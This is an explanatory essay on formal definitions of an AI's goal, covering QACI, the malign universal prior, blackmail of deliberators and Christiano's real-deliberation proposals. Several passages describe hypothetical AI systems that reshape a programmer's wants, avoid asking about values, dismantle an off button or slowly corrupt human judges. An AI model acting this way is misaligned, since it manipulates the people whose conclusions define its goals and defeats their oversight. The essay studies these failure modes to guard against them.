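The minimal specification assumed that the outer AI can find RESULT. On a real computer, the operating system records where each file is stored. A formal definition has only a mathematical model of a world, which is an enormous pattern of bits that changes over time, so the designer has to specify which of those bits are the answer.

Searching for the file's name doesn't work. Suppose the file is named RESULT, and the definition reads whatever follows that word in the simulated world. Ann's file matches, but so does a letter in which she mentions it, or a rival's file with the same name but different contents. If the definition takes the earliest match, the rival only has to write the word before Ann does. The designer could specify "the file on Ann's computer", but would then need a mathematical definition of Ann and her computer.

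In Christiano's 2012 proposal, the designers invent the computer T, so they can easily say where its output is. Finding the person is harder, because H is the simplest model that fits data about a real brain, and that model might not be a person. QACI uses files in the real world, so its definition has to find both the question and the answer.

### How QACI cuts a file out of a world

Leake and Persson call a string of bits stored on a computer a "blob". Their definition searches the successive states of every computable universe for the question blob, giving simpler universes more weight. A location for the blob consists of two programs. One splits a world-state into the blob and everything else, and the other combines a blob with everything else to form a world-state.

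Take a toy world of 12 bits in which the question is the middle four:

1. The world-state is 1011 0110 0010.
2. The splitting program returns the question, 0110, and everything else, 1011 ____ 0010.
3. The joining program inserts a different question, 1001, to give 1011 1001 0010.
4. The definition runs this altered world forward and looks for the answer.

In the real case, the question is the random file, and the user's room, memories and computer stay the same.

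The definition must then find the answer in a world that never existed. An earlier post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, does this by looking for the answer "in the same way" as in the real world. The designers know what the user actually wrote, so the definition can search for programs that extract that text from the real world, then apply the same programs to the altered world. For instance, a program that reads a certain part of the laptop's memory a week after the question would return the real answer in the real world and the hypothetical answer in the altered one.

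Leake and Persson's later version instead uses a signature, a long string that the user attaches to the answer. A function generates the signature from a seed. People must be able to compute this function, but it must require more computation than the AI or the extraction programs can do, since an extraction program that could generate signatures might produce its own signed answer. They suggest a function that needs a quantum computer, with the AI restricted to ordinary computers.

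### Choosing among possible locations

Many pairs of programs pass the basic test of splitting the real world correctly and putting it back together. One pair might work perfectly with the original question but, given any other question, build a world in which a stranger writes the answer. The definition therefore weights the pairs in several ways:

- Simpler programs count for more.
- Programs that take less time to run count for more.
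- A location counts for more if the altered world shares more of its past with the real one.
- Among the world-states where the programs work, the definition uses the closest in time, so that an attacker can't take over the location by planting copies of the file elsewhere in history.

Suppose, to simplify, that the weight is 2^(−length) multiplied by the fraction of the past that the two worlds share. An honest location takes 1,200 bits to describe and shares 90% of the past. The location with the stranger is 3 bits shorter but shares only 1%. The shorter description multiplies its weight by 8, but the smaller shared past divides it by 90, so the honest location has about 11 times the weight.

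The programs may also share information, which the definition counts only once. If it takes 1,000 bits to explain how to read a laptop's memory, and another 50 bits to specify each of four blobs, the total is 1,200 bits instead of 4,200. This favours sets of related locations, such as a question and an answer on the same machine.

Leake and Persson include two large files of observations to help the AI work out which universe it is in. The designers make one file before the question and the other after the question but before the AI's launch. The files could contain the AI's code, a copy of Wikipedia and a full explanation of the QACI plan. The definition requires the question to come before the second file, which excludes any copy of the question that someone creates later.

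### What could go wrong with the search

The earlier QACI post lists several ways the method could fail. One is that most extraction programs return rubbish when applied to an altered world, and the rubbish could outweigh the user's answer.

Whether this happens depends on how random the rubbish is. Suppose the correct location has 1% of the total weight, and the rest is divided equally among rubbish locations, where each action's score is random between 0 and 1. The user gives the best action 1 and a useless action 0, which puts the best action ahead by 0.01. With 1,000 rubbish locations, the random scores typically shift the gap between two actions by about 0.013, so the useless action often gets the higher total. With a million, the shift is only about 0.0004, so the user's scores determine which action ranks higher.

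The post suggests filtering out some of the meaningless answers with a consistency check. The definition could query each location for a comparison of two actions, presented in both orders, and count the answer only if the two results agree. This would exclude a location that always favors whichever action comes first. The post also limits the range of the scores.

These measures don't help against a location that someone controls. If an adversary has 2% of the weight and consistently prefers the useless action, it cancels the user's 1% and leaves the useless action ahead by 0.01. The post warns that the search could find people answering questions anywhere in the world, including in the future, and that hostile intelligences might occupy most of the simple, coherent locations. It proposes strongly favouring locations that causally precede the AI.

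The post also mentions "demons in the solomonoff prior" as a possible concern, which is a problem with weighting by simplicity itself.

### How a short description can hide an agent

The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, assigns a probability to every string of symbols. Each program that takes no input and prints a string gets a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. A string's probability depends on the total weight of the programs that print it.

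To predict what comes after 0101, we keep the programs whose output starts with 0101 and compare their next symbols. Suppose only two programs do this. One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 14 bits long and prints 01011. The first has 2^4 = 16 times the weight of the second, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 16/17, or about 94%.

A program that is 10 bits shorter than another gets 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight. Running time doesn't affect the weight, so a short program that simulates a universe for billions of years can outweigh a slightly longer one that finishes immediately.

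The argument that this prior is "malign" comes from a 2016 blog post by Christiano. Mark Xu explains it in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) using the example of predicting what a person will type next. A program could simulate the person and their surroundings, the whole Earth, or our entire universe. The program that simulates the universe may be the shortest, because the universe's initial state may be much simpler to describe than the Earth. Another program could simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and then print those inhabitants' prediction of what the person will type.

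Those inhabitants might have goals that extend to other universes. If they realize that people elsewhere make decisions using the universal prior, they can predict the data accurately for a long time and then change their prediction at an important moment. The program only has to specify simple laws, a starting state from which such agents evolve, and where to read the output. It doesn't have to contain an instruction to deceive anyone.

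That place is the output channel for the prediction. Xu describes, for example, a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. People could control this program's output by moving iron. The program is complicated, so it has little weight, but agents could look for simpler channels and control several at once.

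It may seem that a program with agents in it must be longer than an honest one. The following invented numbers show how it could be shorter:

| Part of the description | Honest program (bits) | Program with agents (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of a universe | 400 | 380 |
| Which sensor in our world to predict | 600 | 560 |
| Where the agents put their output | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 990 |

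The program with agents then has 1,024 times the weight of the honest one. If only these two programs fit the data so far, the program with agents would determine 99.9% of the next prediction. If its output channel took 70 bits to describe instead of 50, it would be 10 bits longer than the honest program and would determine only 0.1%.

The agents save bits on the choice of sensor because they have reason to predict only the sensors that influence important decisions made with a version of the prior that favours their universe. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a version, which saves 20 to 30 bits, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough, which saves another 10.

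Xu also estimates that 10 to 1,000 bytes are enough to specify a universe with agents, while any program that fits the data behind an important decision must be about a million bytes long. Even a small fraction of that length can be decisive. If the program with agents were 1,000 bytes longer than the honest one, its weight would be smaller by a factor of 2^8000.

The lengths also depend on the programming language. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes them by at most a constant, because an interpreter for either can be written in the other. But that constant can easily exceed 10 bits, so the seemingly technical choice of language could decide which program wins.

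### Where this affects the definition of the goal

Christiano (2011) wrote about these problems in *Hazards for formal specifications*, before he published his formal proposal. He considered definitions that pick out a human by finding the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour. That program might describe the whole universe and give us little information about the person in particular. Or it might describe a world where a more powerful agent simulates the person and controls what they experience, without the person noticing.

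If this happens in the 2012 proposal, the mistake is in U itself. When the simplest model is a universe of agents who imitate the person, those agents are the deliberators, so an AI that worked out U perfectly would serve them.

A different mistake occurs when the definition identifies the right person but the outer AI predicts that person's conclusions using something like the universal prior. U is then correct, but the AI has false beliefs about it. A better prediction method would fix this, but it wouldn't fix a definition that picks out the wrong deliberators.

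QACI could have both problems because it weights universes and locations by simplicity. But it also penalizes slow extraction programs and requires the altered world to share its past with the real one, so simplicity alone would not let a universe of agents control the output.

### Predicting a year in a sealed room

Jessica Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* examines a case close to Ann's. A person thinks for a year in a sealed room and then writes an answer. Before the year begins, others give a predictor a sequence of bits from a sensor and ask what comes next. The next bits will be the person's answer, so an accurate predictor would give the others the result of a year's thought in advance.

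If the predictor uses the universal prior, agents in another universe have an advantage over the honest program. They can take into account that somebody is feeding this string to a predictor with a particular prior, which makes it much more worthwhile to predict than most strings. The universal prior by itself can't reflect this fact. Taylor considers four kinds of repair.

The predictor could take the same fact into account by treating itself as a physical object in the world it predicts. Its prediction then depends on how many such objects there are. If alien civilizations guess the opening bits, they can build many predictors and feed them those bits followed by their own message. If there are 999 of these for every real predictor, and the predictor assigns equal probability to being any of them, it gives the aliens' message a probability of 99.9%.

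If the predictor learned to ignore simulations, the aliens could use real planets instead. Taylor imagines "zoos", Earth-like planets where tiny machines influence what the person in the room writes. Testing whether the world is physically real would not expose the zoos, because they are real.

The predictor could instead give more weight to planets that have more influence over the universe. If the real Earth will influence a million times as much as a zoo, it outweighs the 999 fakes. But the designer needs to know beforehand which parts of the universe matter. If the measure of influence wrongly counts an empty region as valuable, the aliens can give their zoos control of that region. Taylor was pessimistic about getting the measure right before the predictor had learned anything, and reports that Christiano was too.

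The last fix is to penalize programs that need a lot of computation, since simulating a universe to predict one person is extremely slow. Taylor doubts that this would be enough, because a program could reason in general terms about how likely Earth is to be in a zoo, without simulating the aliens in detail, and a program that did this might be both short and fast. A commenter asked how such a program could determine what the aliens wanted to write without simulating them. Taylor also mentions Christiano's view that a neural network is probably safe if every step of its computation needs its own separately learned parameters, so that extra computation always requires more parameters.

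### How convincing is the argument?

One reason for doubt is the universal prior's strong guarantee of accuracy. If a 1,000-bit program predicts the data perfectly, the prior's total prediction error over all time is at most about 1,000 bits. Agents who keep making false predictions therefore lose their influence.

But they may need only one false prediction. Suppose a program with agents correctly predicts a million sensor readings and then gives a false version of Ann's answer. When the true answer arrives, the program loses all its weight, but by then people may have acted on the false one. The guarantee limits the number of mistakes, but not how much harm each one can do. If the deliberation is purely hypothetical, the true answer never arrives, so nothing corrects the prediction.

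Critics also doubt that the agents could find anyone to influence. No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so neither the agents nor the people they hope to influence can do so. Real predictors have to favour fast programs, and simulating a universe that evolves a civilization is very slow. Defenders answer that the agents need only a rough idea of how somebody else makes predictions, which they could get without reproducing that predictor's calculations.

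Agents with different goals might also cancel each other out. Xu replies that one simple universe could have most of the weight for any particular decision. Even if 100 universes had equal influence, the agents in each could try to control the output with a probability of 1% and otherwise leave it to the others.

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the universal prior isn't essential to the problem. He imagines people asking an honest, superintelligent predictor whether their president will later approve of going to war with some aliens or of giving in to them. War is the better choice. But the predictor reasons that it is probably in a simulation, whose creators will arrange for the president to approve of giving in. So it predicts that the president will approve of giving in, and the real people who ask it surrender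 territory needlessly.

According to Matolcsi, people's main mistake was asking for a probability when they should have cared about expected value. Suppose the predictor is 99% sure it is in a small simulation, but the decision matters a million times more in the real world. Multiplying probability by importance gives 0.99 for the simulation and 10,000 for the real world, so people should act as though the world is real.

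This answer works for someone who already knows what matters, but the outer AI doesn't, because its goal is the unknown result of the deliberation. A commenter on Taylor's post made a similar point about AIs that learn their goals by observing a person. If aliens can corrupt the AI's predictions about that person, they can also corrupt what it learns to value, and therefore its judgement of what is important. Leake and Persson considered having QACI return a utility function, so that the AI might discount worlds where it has little influence over the future, but they weren't sure how to do this or whether it would help.

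Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, says he now partly accepts the argument. He used to think that if the universal prior gives a high probability to being in a simulation, we should take that possibility seriously too, so nobody is being attacked. Conversations at a conference persuaded him that the prior makes a real mistake, because it doesn't assume that the predictor is a physical thing inside the world. Under the prior, the data could just as well come from the inside of a star, so an honest program needs extra bits to specify that they come from a sensor attached to some decision-maker. A program with agents can skip most of those bits, because agents would only bother to influence decision-makers.

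He still lists many conditions that would have to hold. The agents' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a lot of computing power. Its inhabitants must care about other universes, and may have to coordinate with rivals who have the same plan. The universe they target must be simple enough to simulate, and the people in it must be able to reason about the agents.

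The agents' program also loses weight whenever they could interfere and don't. If it gives them a 50% chance of interfering at each important moment, ten such moments without interference reduce its weight by a factor of 1,024, which cancels the 10-bit advantage in the table. Agents who wait for a single decision avoid most of this loss, but specifying that decision takes bits.

Wyeth guessed that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and he was unsure whether the question mattered for AI alignment. Matolcsi thought it probably didn't matter in the real world, at least in the intermediate term. Some who replied to Wyeth were more skeptical of the argument than he was. One expected it to fail if anybody tried to formalize it, and preferred to consider a version of the prior that limits the length and running time of programs. Another answered that even in that version,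 a program with its own goals could predict well and wait.

The dispute was still unresolved in 2026. In June, Wyeth's post was the newest entry on LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* page, which collects the forum's posts on the subject. Nobody has produced an accepted proof that the prior is malign or that it is safe, and the estimates of program lengths are too rough to resolve a 10-bit difference.

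There are also independent reasons not to treat the universal prior as a neutral standard. Sterkenburg (2026) argues that the Solomonoff approach fails two plausible computability requirements for a universal predictor, with a proof that generalizes an argument by Hilary Putnam. He also questions whether the approach provides a foundation for Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. A designer who weights locations by simplicity therefore makes a substantive assumption about which worlds are likely, and could reasonably choose a different one.

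The doubts about practice are more reassuring for an AI that only makes predictions than for one whose goal is defined using "the simplest model". Engineers can test a predictor, replace it, or add a safeguard when it makes a mistake. If the definition picks out the wrong deliberators, the AI treats their conclusions as its goal, and a more accurate AI follows them more closely. The designer can reduce this risk by requiring the model to meet conditions besides being short, as QACI does with its rules about time and shared history.

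### Threats from a distance

Locating the right person doesn't prevent outsiders from influencing what that person writes. Ann has an unlimited computer, so she could simulate a distant civilization and discover that someone there has committed to doing something terrible unless she gives the outer AI a particular goal. If she takes the threat seriously, she might write that goal into RESULT. The outer AI would then pursue the blackmailer's goal, even though the definition correctly located what Ann wrote.

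In 2013 Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, announced a new argument against Christiano's scheme. He wrote that he had discussed it with Christiano, who agreed it was serious. He didn't explain the argument in detail because it depended on "basilisks", the forum's name for ideas that may harm people who think about them, and LessWrong didn't then allow discussion of these. The replies make clear that blackmail was the central issue.

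Yudkowsky doubted that Christiano's approach was on the right track in any case. He agreed that blackmail could let a remote attacker take control of an AI whose designers hadn't prepared for it, but he didn't think the problem was specific to indirect normativity. He said it would affect any AI that uses a logical decision theory, the family that includes updateless decision theory, and could affect one that uses causal decision theory if it met agents who could make credible commitments. He said MIRI workshops were trying to work out how an agent could make blackmail pointless.

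Suppose the blackmailer gains 10 if Ann gives in and loses 1 by carrying out the threat if she refuses. If she gives in with probability r, the blackmailer's expected gain from making the threat is 10r − (1 − r), which is positive only if r is above 1/11, or about 9%. If Ann refuses more than 91% of the time, and the blackmailer can predict this, the blackmailer should expect to lose by threatening her.

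Ann might not manage this. The threatened harm could be so bad that she gives in, or she might fail to tell a threat from an ordinary offer. Nesov doubted that the two clearly differ. He suspected that people call something blackmail mostly because it feels like very unfair bargaining, which can happen to anyone who bargains badly against a smart opponent. His solution was to learn to bargain well, and to avoid bargaining with strong opponents until then.

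Nesov also argued that the deliberators can deal with any problem people notice today, which is much the same answer Armstrong had received about corrupted deliberators. Here they could refuse to bargain before they were ready and avoid tools they didn't understand. He concluded that only problems nobody can solve are critical for the definition. He thought it more plausible that the outer AI would have a bad decision theory, lose a bargaining game with someone else, and in effect give up on working out what the deliberators wanted.

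His answer depends on Ann recognizing the danger before she runs the simulation that exposes her to it. The designer could help by first giving her a computer too weak to simulate distant civilizations, and letting her ask for more power after she has studied the problem. A QACI user working for a week on an ordinary laptop starts in roughly this position. The outer AI would still need its own protection, because it has to act in the real world while it is uncertain what Ann will decide, and a blackmailer can threaten it directly.

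## Does deliberation by real people avoid these problems?

Christiano later replaced the hypothetical person at the unlimited computer with living people, who work out what they want in the real world while the AI keeps them safe. With this actual deliberation, the designer no longer has to construct H from brain data, and Ann can think at home. But she now lives in the same world as the outer AI, so the AI can affect her conclusions.

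Christiano was looking for a utility function that would justify a policy connected with his post *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Under this policy, an AI protects people, gathers resources and influence for them, and later uses these as they direct. His first answer, in a forum comment, kept much of the 2012 proposal. People deliberate however they like, and they can review everything the AI observed and did. After a very long time they rate its behaviour from −1 to 1, where 0 means that nothing morally relevant happened. The main difference is that these people exist, which he expected to make the approach safer and easier to implement, though it also adds complications.

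### Why he changed the definition

When asked what was wrong with the 2012 version, Christiano said he mainly worried that an AI might be able to acquire power without being able to reason about so abstract a definition. He worried to a lesser degree that the hypothetical people are very unlike real ones, so they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different conclusions from ours.

The new definition uses predictions that a capable AI should find easy. Any AI that seeks power has to predict how the future will go and be good at simple predictions about people. The old U was a fact about an enormous calculation. To connect that calculation with the behaviour of real humans, an AI would in effect have to rely on the reasoning of people with a lot of help from computers, so Christiano thought the designer might as well define the goal by what those people would say.

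He also wanted the deliberators to be indistinguishable from ordinary people. Ideally, nobody in the new version concludes, as H soon would, that she exists only to help define a utility function. People may still hand some of their thinking to a simulation, but only if they choose to.

### The definition in *Eliciting latent knowledge*

The fullest account is in an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded. ARC wanted to train AIs to answer questions truthfully about things they know but don't tell anyone. For example, an AI guarding a diamond might know that a thief has swapped it for a fake, although the camera still shows a diamond.

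The appendix assumes that somebody has succeeded, but only for questions that already make sense to people and have a clear answer. Ann can ask whether she will be alive tomorrow, or whether an actor will have taken her place. She can't ask how good an action's consequences are. The definition therefore builds up to that judgement in steps:

1. The AI considers many possible futures. In one it locks Ann's door tonight, and in another it leaves the door open. Each future contains a version of Ann 24 hours from now.
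2. Ann asks what happened to each version and picks the one she would most like to make the next decision. This is a local judgement. If one of them missed a meal, she will probably prefer another. She may also choose a different person, for instance if she is about to die.
3. The person she picked chooses the next delegate in the same way. Because that person is in the future, the AI has to predict the choice.
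4. This continues for "a long time". The AI then picks an action by predicting how much the final delegate would like it.

The judges are therefore a chain of people, and the last one rates how much they like an action. The definition has no exact stopping rule, only "a long time", but ARC didn't intend it to be fully precise. ARC adds in a footnote that in practice each delegate should help choose between worlds as well as between delegates, so the AI would have a utility function at every stage.

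Each delegate here has lived through the days before, whereas QACI restarts the same person for each week in its chain. Most of the delegates will never exist, because the AI can bring about only one of the futures it considers. They are real only in the sense that they lead ordinary lives in those possible futures. Christiano's forum comment goes further and ties values to what people actually conclude.

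Small mistakes can add up over such a chain, as they can with QACI's notes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* accepts this risk because people already face it. Their choices today affect who they will be tomorrow, with or without an AI.

The AI doesn't need to predict the final delegate's opinions in detail. Whatever she thinks, she will probably be unhappy if she has no power to act on it. The AI can therefore protect people, gather influence for them and wait. A hostile AI that gathers resources for its own future copies has to reason about a similar chain, so ARC hoped that an equally capable friendly AI could reason about this one.

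Christiano's questioner doubted this, because the chain might lead to someone in a strange future that the AI considers very unlikely and therefore predicts badly. Christiano replied that the delegates should closely resemble the people who will actually exist. The questioner also asked how to get the final delegate's opinion about a decision Ann faces today. A copy of her in a simulated office would know she was not in the real world.

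Christiano answered that each delegate only has to describe what she wants for her own future. If the AI can't provide it, that counts against the earlier actions that left the AI too weak to help. He admitted a flaw in this that he didn't know how to handle. A wiser Ann may discover that something in her past went badly, but keep quiet because the AI would respond by choosing a different past, in which she never exists.

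### When the AI can change the answer

If the AI's goal is whatever Ann concludes, the AI can succeed by changing her conclusion. In Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation*, a programmer tells an AI to do what he wants. The AI gives a world a score of 20 if he weakly wants X and has 20 units of it, and 60 if he strongly wants Y and has 30 units of it. If X is hard to get and Y is iron atoms, the AI alters the programmer until he strongly wants iron, then makes a lot of it.

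Yudkowsky considered some patches and rejected them all. If the designer caps the utility, the AI still gains by making the programmer want something the AI can supply with near certainty. If the AI may not modify the programmer at all, it can't talk to him, because conversation changes people. If the designer forbids particular methods, the AI looks for others.

He compared two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, one works out 2 + 3. The other predicts what it will display, so any number it displays is correct. The 2012 proposal is like the calculator that adds, because H's conclusion doesn't depend on anything that happens to living people. A goal defined as "whatever people actually conclude" is like the calculator that predicts its own display.

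Armstrong's 2015 paper on motivated value selection gives a numerical example in which the AI avoids a question instead of altering anyone. The AI considers it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people, and it can produce either one cake or three deaths. It has worked out that if it asks, people will say that cakes are right, and it would then bake one cake for a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, it still gives each value a weight of one half, and three deaths have an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

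Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change the AI's expected probability that a value is correct. An AI that knows people will say "cakes" must therefore favour cakes already, and it gains nothing by staying ignorant.

Even under the simple rule, the AI can have a reason to avoid asking people about values. Say it can make three of one thing or one of the other, but will find out which is which only just before it acts. It expects 1.5 if it hears nothing about values. If it expects people to say the harder option is right, it expects only 1 after asking, so it again avoids asking. Yet the probability that cakes are right is one half either way. The rule therefore has to hold given any fact the AI might learn, and Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that satisfies this stronger version.

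The paper's indifferent agent receives a correction that cancels whatever it expects to gain or lose when people change its goal. This would remove the AI's motive to manipulate Ann, but actual deliberation also depends on the AI protecting her. Armstrong notes that an AI that doesn't care whether anyone presses its off button may take the button apart for materials. Similarly, an AI that doesn't care what Ann concludes has no reason to stop somebody else from manipulating her.

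### Multiplying the scores

Christiano's proposed fix gives the AI a stake in every stage of the deliberation, starting with Ann's narrow preferences about the next hour or so. Ann may not know whether her company will be worth anything in ten years, but she knows she doesn't want to break her neck, and she wants a hamburger if she has asked for one. These preferences are easier to identify than her considered view of the universe, and they cover most of what could interrupt her thinking.

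The AI can't simply add them up. If it killed Ann and put a cooperative robot in her place, one terrible hour would disappear among thousands of pleasant ones. Christiano therefore combines three things:

- For each short period, Ann looks at the person she became and estimates how much of her value she lost by being replaced with that person. The loss runs from 0% to 100%, and is normally tiny.
- Once people have become wise enough to understand everything the original AI understood, and more, they give a final score. It runs from 0% for a barren universe to 100% for one that they have used in the best possible way.
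- The AI's utility is the product of the final score and the fraction of value that survived each period.

If F is the final score and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the losses in n periods, then

U = F × (1 − ℓ₁) × (1 − ℓ₂) × … × (1 − ℓₙ)

Ten years contain 87,600 hours. If Ann loses one millionth of her value each hour, the surviving fraction is 0.999999 to the power of 87,600, or about 0.916. A final score of 0.8 then gives a utility of about 0.73. If somebody completely corrupts her in one of those hours, that hour's factor is 0 and so is the whole product. The average of the hourly factors would fall only from 0.999999 to 0.999988.

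The result depends heavily on tiny numbers that nobody is used to estimating:

| Loss per hour | Value left after 10 years | Value left after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.991 | 0.916 |
| 1 in a million | 0.916 | 0.416 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.416 | 0.0002 |

The scheme also has a stopping rule, which ends the deliberation when people understand more than the original AI did. This is better than "stop when they have got it right", because it compares people with a particular machine instead of with an unknown truth. But Christiano gave no test for when they have passed that point, and the AI's utility may depend heavily on when they do. With a loss of one millionth per hour, each further year lowers the utility by about 0.9%, whereas extra time for hypothetical Ann did not lower it. If people would give a score of 0.80 after 10 years or 0.84 after 20, the products are 0.73 and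 0.71, so the AI gets more utility if they finish after 10.

The output is a long list of percentages. Christiano left out negative outcomes to keep things simple. If the final score could be negative, as in his earlier scale from −1 to 1, an AI that expected −0.5 could raise the product to 0 by corrupting Ann completely. With a minimum of 0, it can't gain this way, but a universe full of suffering scores no worse than an empty one.

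The product also needs almost no separate rule for a default value. If everyone dies in the third year, nobody gives a final score, but the loss in the hour they die is 100%. The designer only has to add that a missing final score counts as 0.

Christiano thought this way of combining the numbers had a lot of problems, though he expected something along these lines to work.

### Changes too small to notice

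A commenter asked why the AI wouldn't also tamper with the hourly judgements, perhaps through small, hidden changes that accumulate until people are wise enough to give the final score but want something trivial. Christiano hoped that any tampering serious enough to corrupt the final judgement would get a local score of about 0, since the person it produced would no longer be a guide to what is valuable.

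That hope depends on judges who can notice very small losses. Suppose an honest AI would get a final score of 0.6, and an AI that slowly reshapes Ann over ten years could get 1. Tampering gives the AI a higher score unless the extra hourly losses reduce the product by more than 40%. Ann would have to notice, on average, an additional loss of about six millionths of her value per hour.

Christiano acknowledged that whoever makes the local judgements must understand the situation as well as the AI does. He regarded this as the main part of the safety problem, which was why he was working on honest answers. The advantage of his scheme is that Ann only has to recognize interference with her deliberation and doesn't have to know yet what she values.

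Honest answers to narrow questions won't reveal all interference. In an example from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a person watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants the universe to contain more paperclips. Five years later, they decide paperclips are wonderful. Nothing looks wrong on any single day, and if people can't understand the influence, the AI may truthfully describe it as chance.

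ARC suggests comparing the viewer with other possible versions of the same person. For example, Ann might be equally happy to watch any of 1,000 advertisements. The version of her who watches one of them rates a world of paperclips at 1, and the 999 versions who watch the others rate it at 0.01. The average is about 0.011, so the AI should keep her away from the advertisement that leads to the rating of 1, even if neither she nor the AI knows how it works.

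Averaging can also give the wrong answer. If people reason well only in air much like ours and slowly lose their judgement in most other mixtures, then most versions of Ann would have slightly impaired judgement, and the average would reflect their views. ARC would therefore give more weight to conditions like those humans are adapted to. The comparison also requires the AI to answer questions about what would have happened if other agents had acted differently. ARC thought this might remain an open problem even after AIs answered narrow questions honestly.

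A related danger is that the AI persuades people to be content with very little, because this is easier than gathering resources for them. To prevent this, ARC proposes that people from one possible future judge another. Suppose the AI has persuaded Ann, who lives in a poor future, to rate it at 1. If an evaluator from another future rates Ann's at 0.2 and a rich one at 0.7, the AI gains nothing by persuading her. However, the evaluator may have different values from the people who would live in the future being judged, or may favour their own future.

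### Isolation or protection

Nesov, who had argued in 2012 that deliberators should return their result blindly, thought that a hypothetical process was more robust than real deliberation in one respect. If the definition prevents the AI from influencing the process, an early misunderstanding doesn't change the goal. The AI may behave very badly for a while, but it corrects itself as it calculates the result more accurately. With real people, the AI's early behaviour can harm the only people who could correct it. An AI that wrongly predicts that Ann wants constant entertainment may keep her so occupied that she never disagrees.

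Christiano agreed that the two approaches differed most in whether the reflection was actual or hypothetical. He expected real people to move into computer emulations eventually, partly for the speed, so even actual deliberation might end up running on a computer.

Christiano and Nesov disagreed about how hard it is to predict the people involved. Christiano pointed out that well-calibrated predictions about a person can take far less computing power than a human brain uses, while a perfect imitation probably needs far more. Nesov thought that useful predictions about a long deliberation would have to contain something that makes decisions much as the original people would. Nobody knows whether it would have the same values as those people.

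Nesov also saw an advantage in using real people, because the designer doesn't have to define an imitation of them. He suggested that real people could first use a period of safety to work out how to imitate themselves reliably, and that a hypothetical process built from those imitations could then guide the AI. But he doubted that anyone could reach that period of safety without first working out a good deal about human values.

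In the forum thread *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, a reply describes ARC's aim as giving people time, space and safety to decide what they want. People should also decide when and how AI takes part in their reflection, without competition forcing the decision. A commenter worried about people who sincerely want to hurt others and would resist any change to that wish. The protection that lets other people think in peace would also let these people keep their views.

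Real people who deliberate also have to stay powerful enough for their conclusions to matter. The strategy-stealing assumption, the subject of Christiano's 2019 post of that name, is that for any strategy a hostile AI could use to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of people has a comparable one. Wei Dai objected that people make mistakes, so an AI that respects their short-term wishes will go along with those mistakes and may lose to an AI that plans without such restraint.

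Christiano replied that he meant what people would prefer on reflection, including a wish to gain influence they can use later. Ann can't always tell whether she is in control of her company, so an AI that gives weight to her wish to be in control has to consider what she would think if she understood the situation. The plan to rely on real deliberation therefore still includes a small hypothetical one. Christiano thought that some idealized process of reflection was the best available way to capture a person's actual preferences, but he accepted that any particular process might fail.

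Carlsmith has since argued, in a talk on whether good values can compete, that the danger would remain even if researchers had solved the technical alignment problem. Those who value things such as beauty or the prevention of suffering might lose to agents with "locust-like" values, who pursue growth and power for their own sake. Suppose that deliberating people and a rival of this kind start with equal resources, and that the people's resources grow by 2% a year while the rival's grow by 3%. After a century of deliberation, the people would control about 27% of the total.
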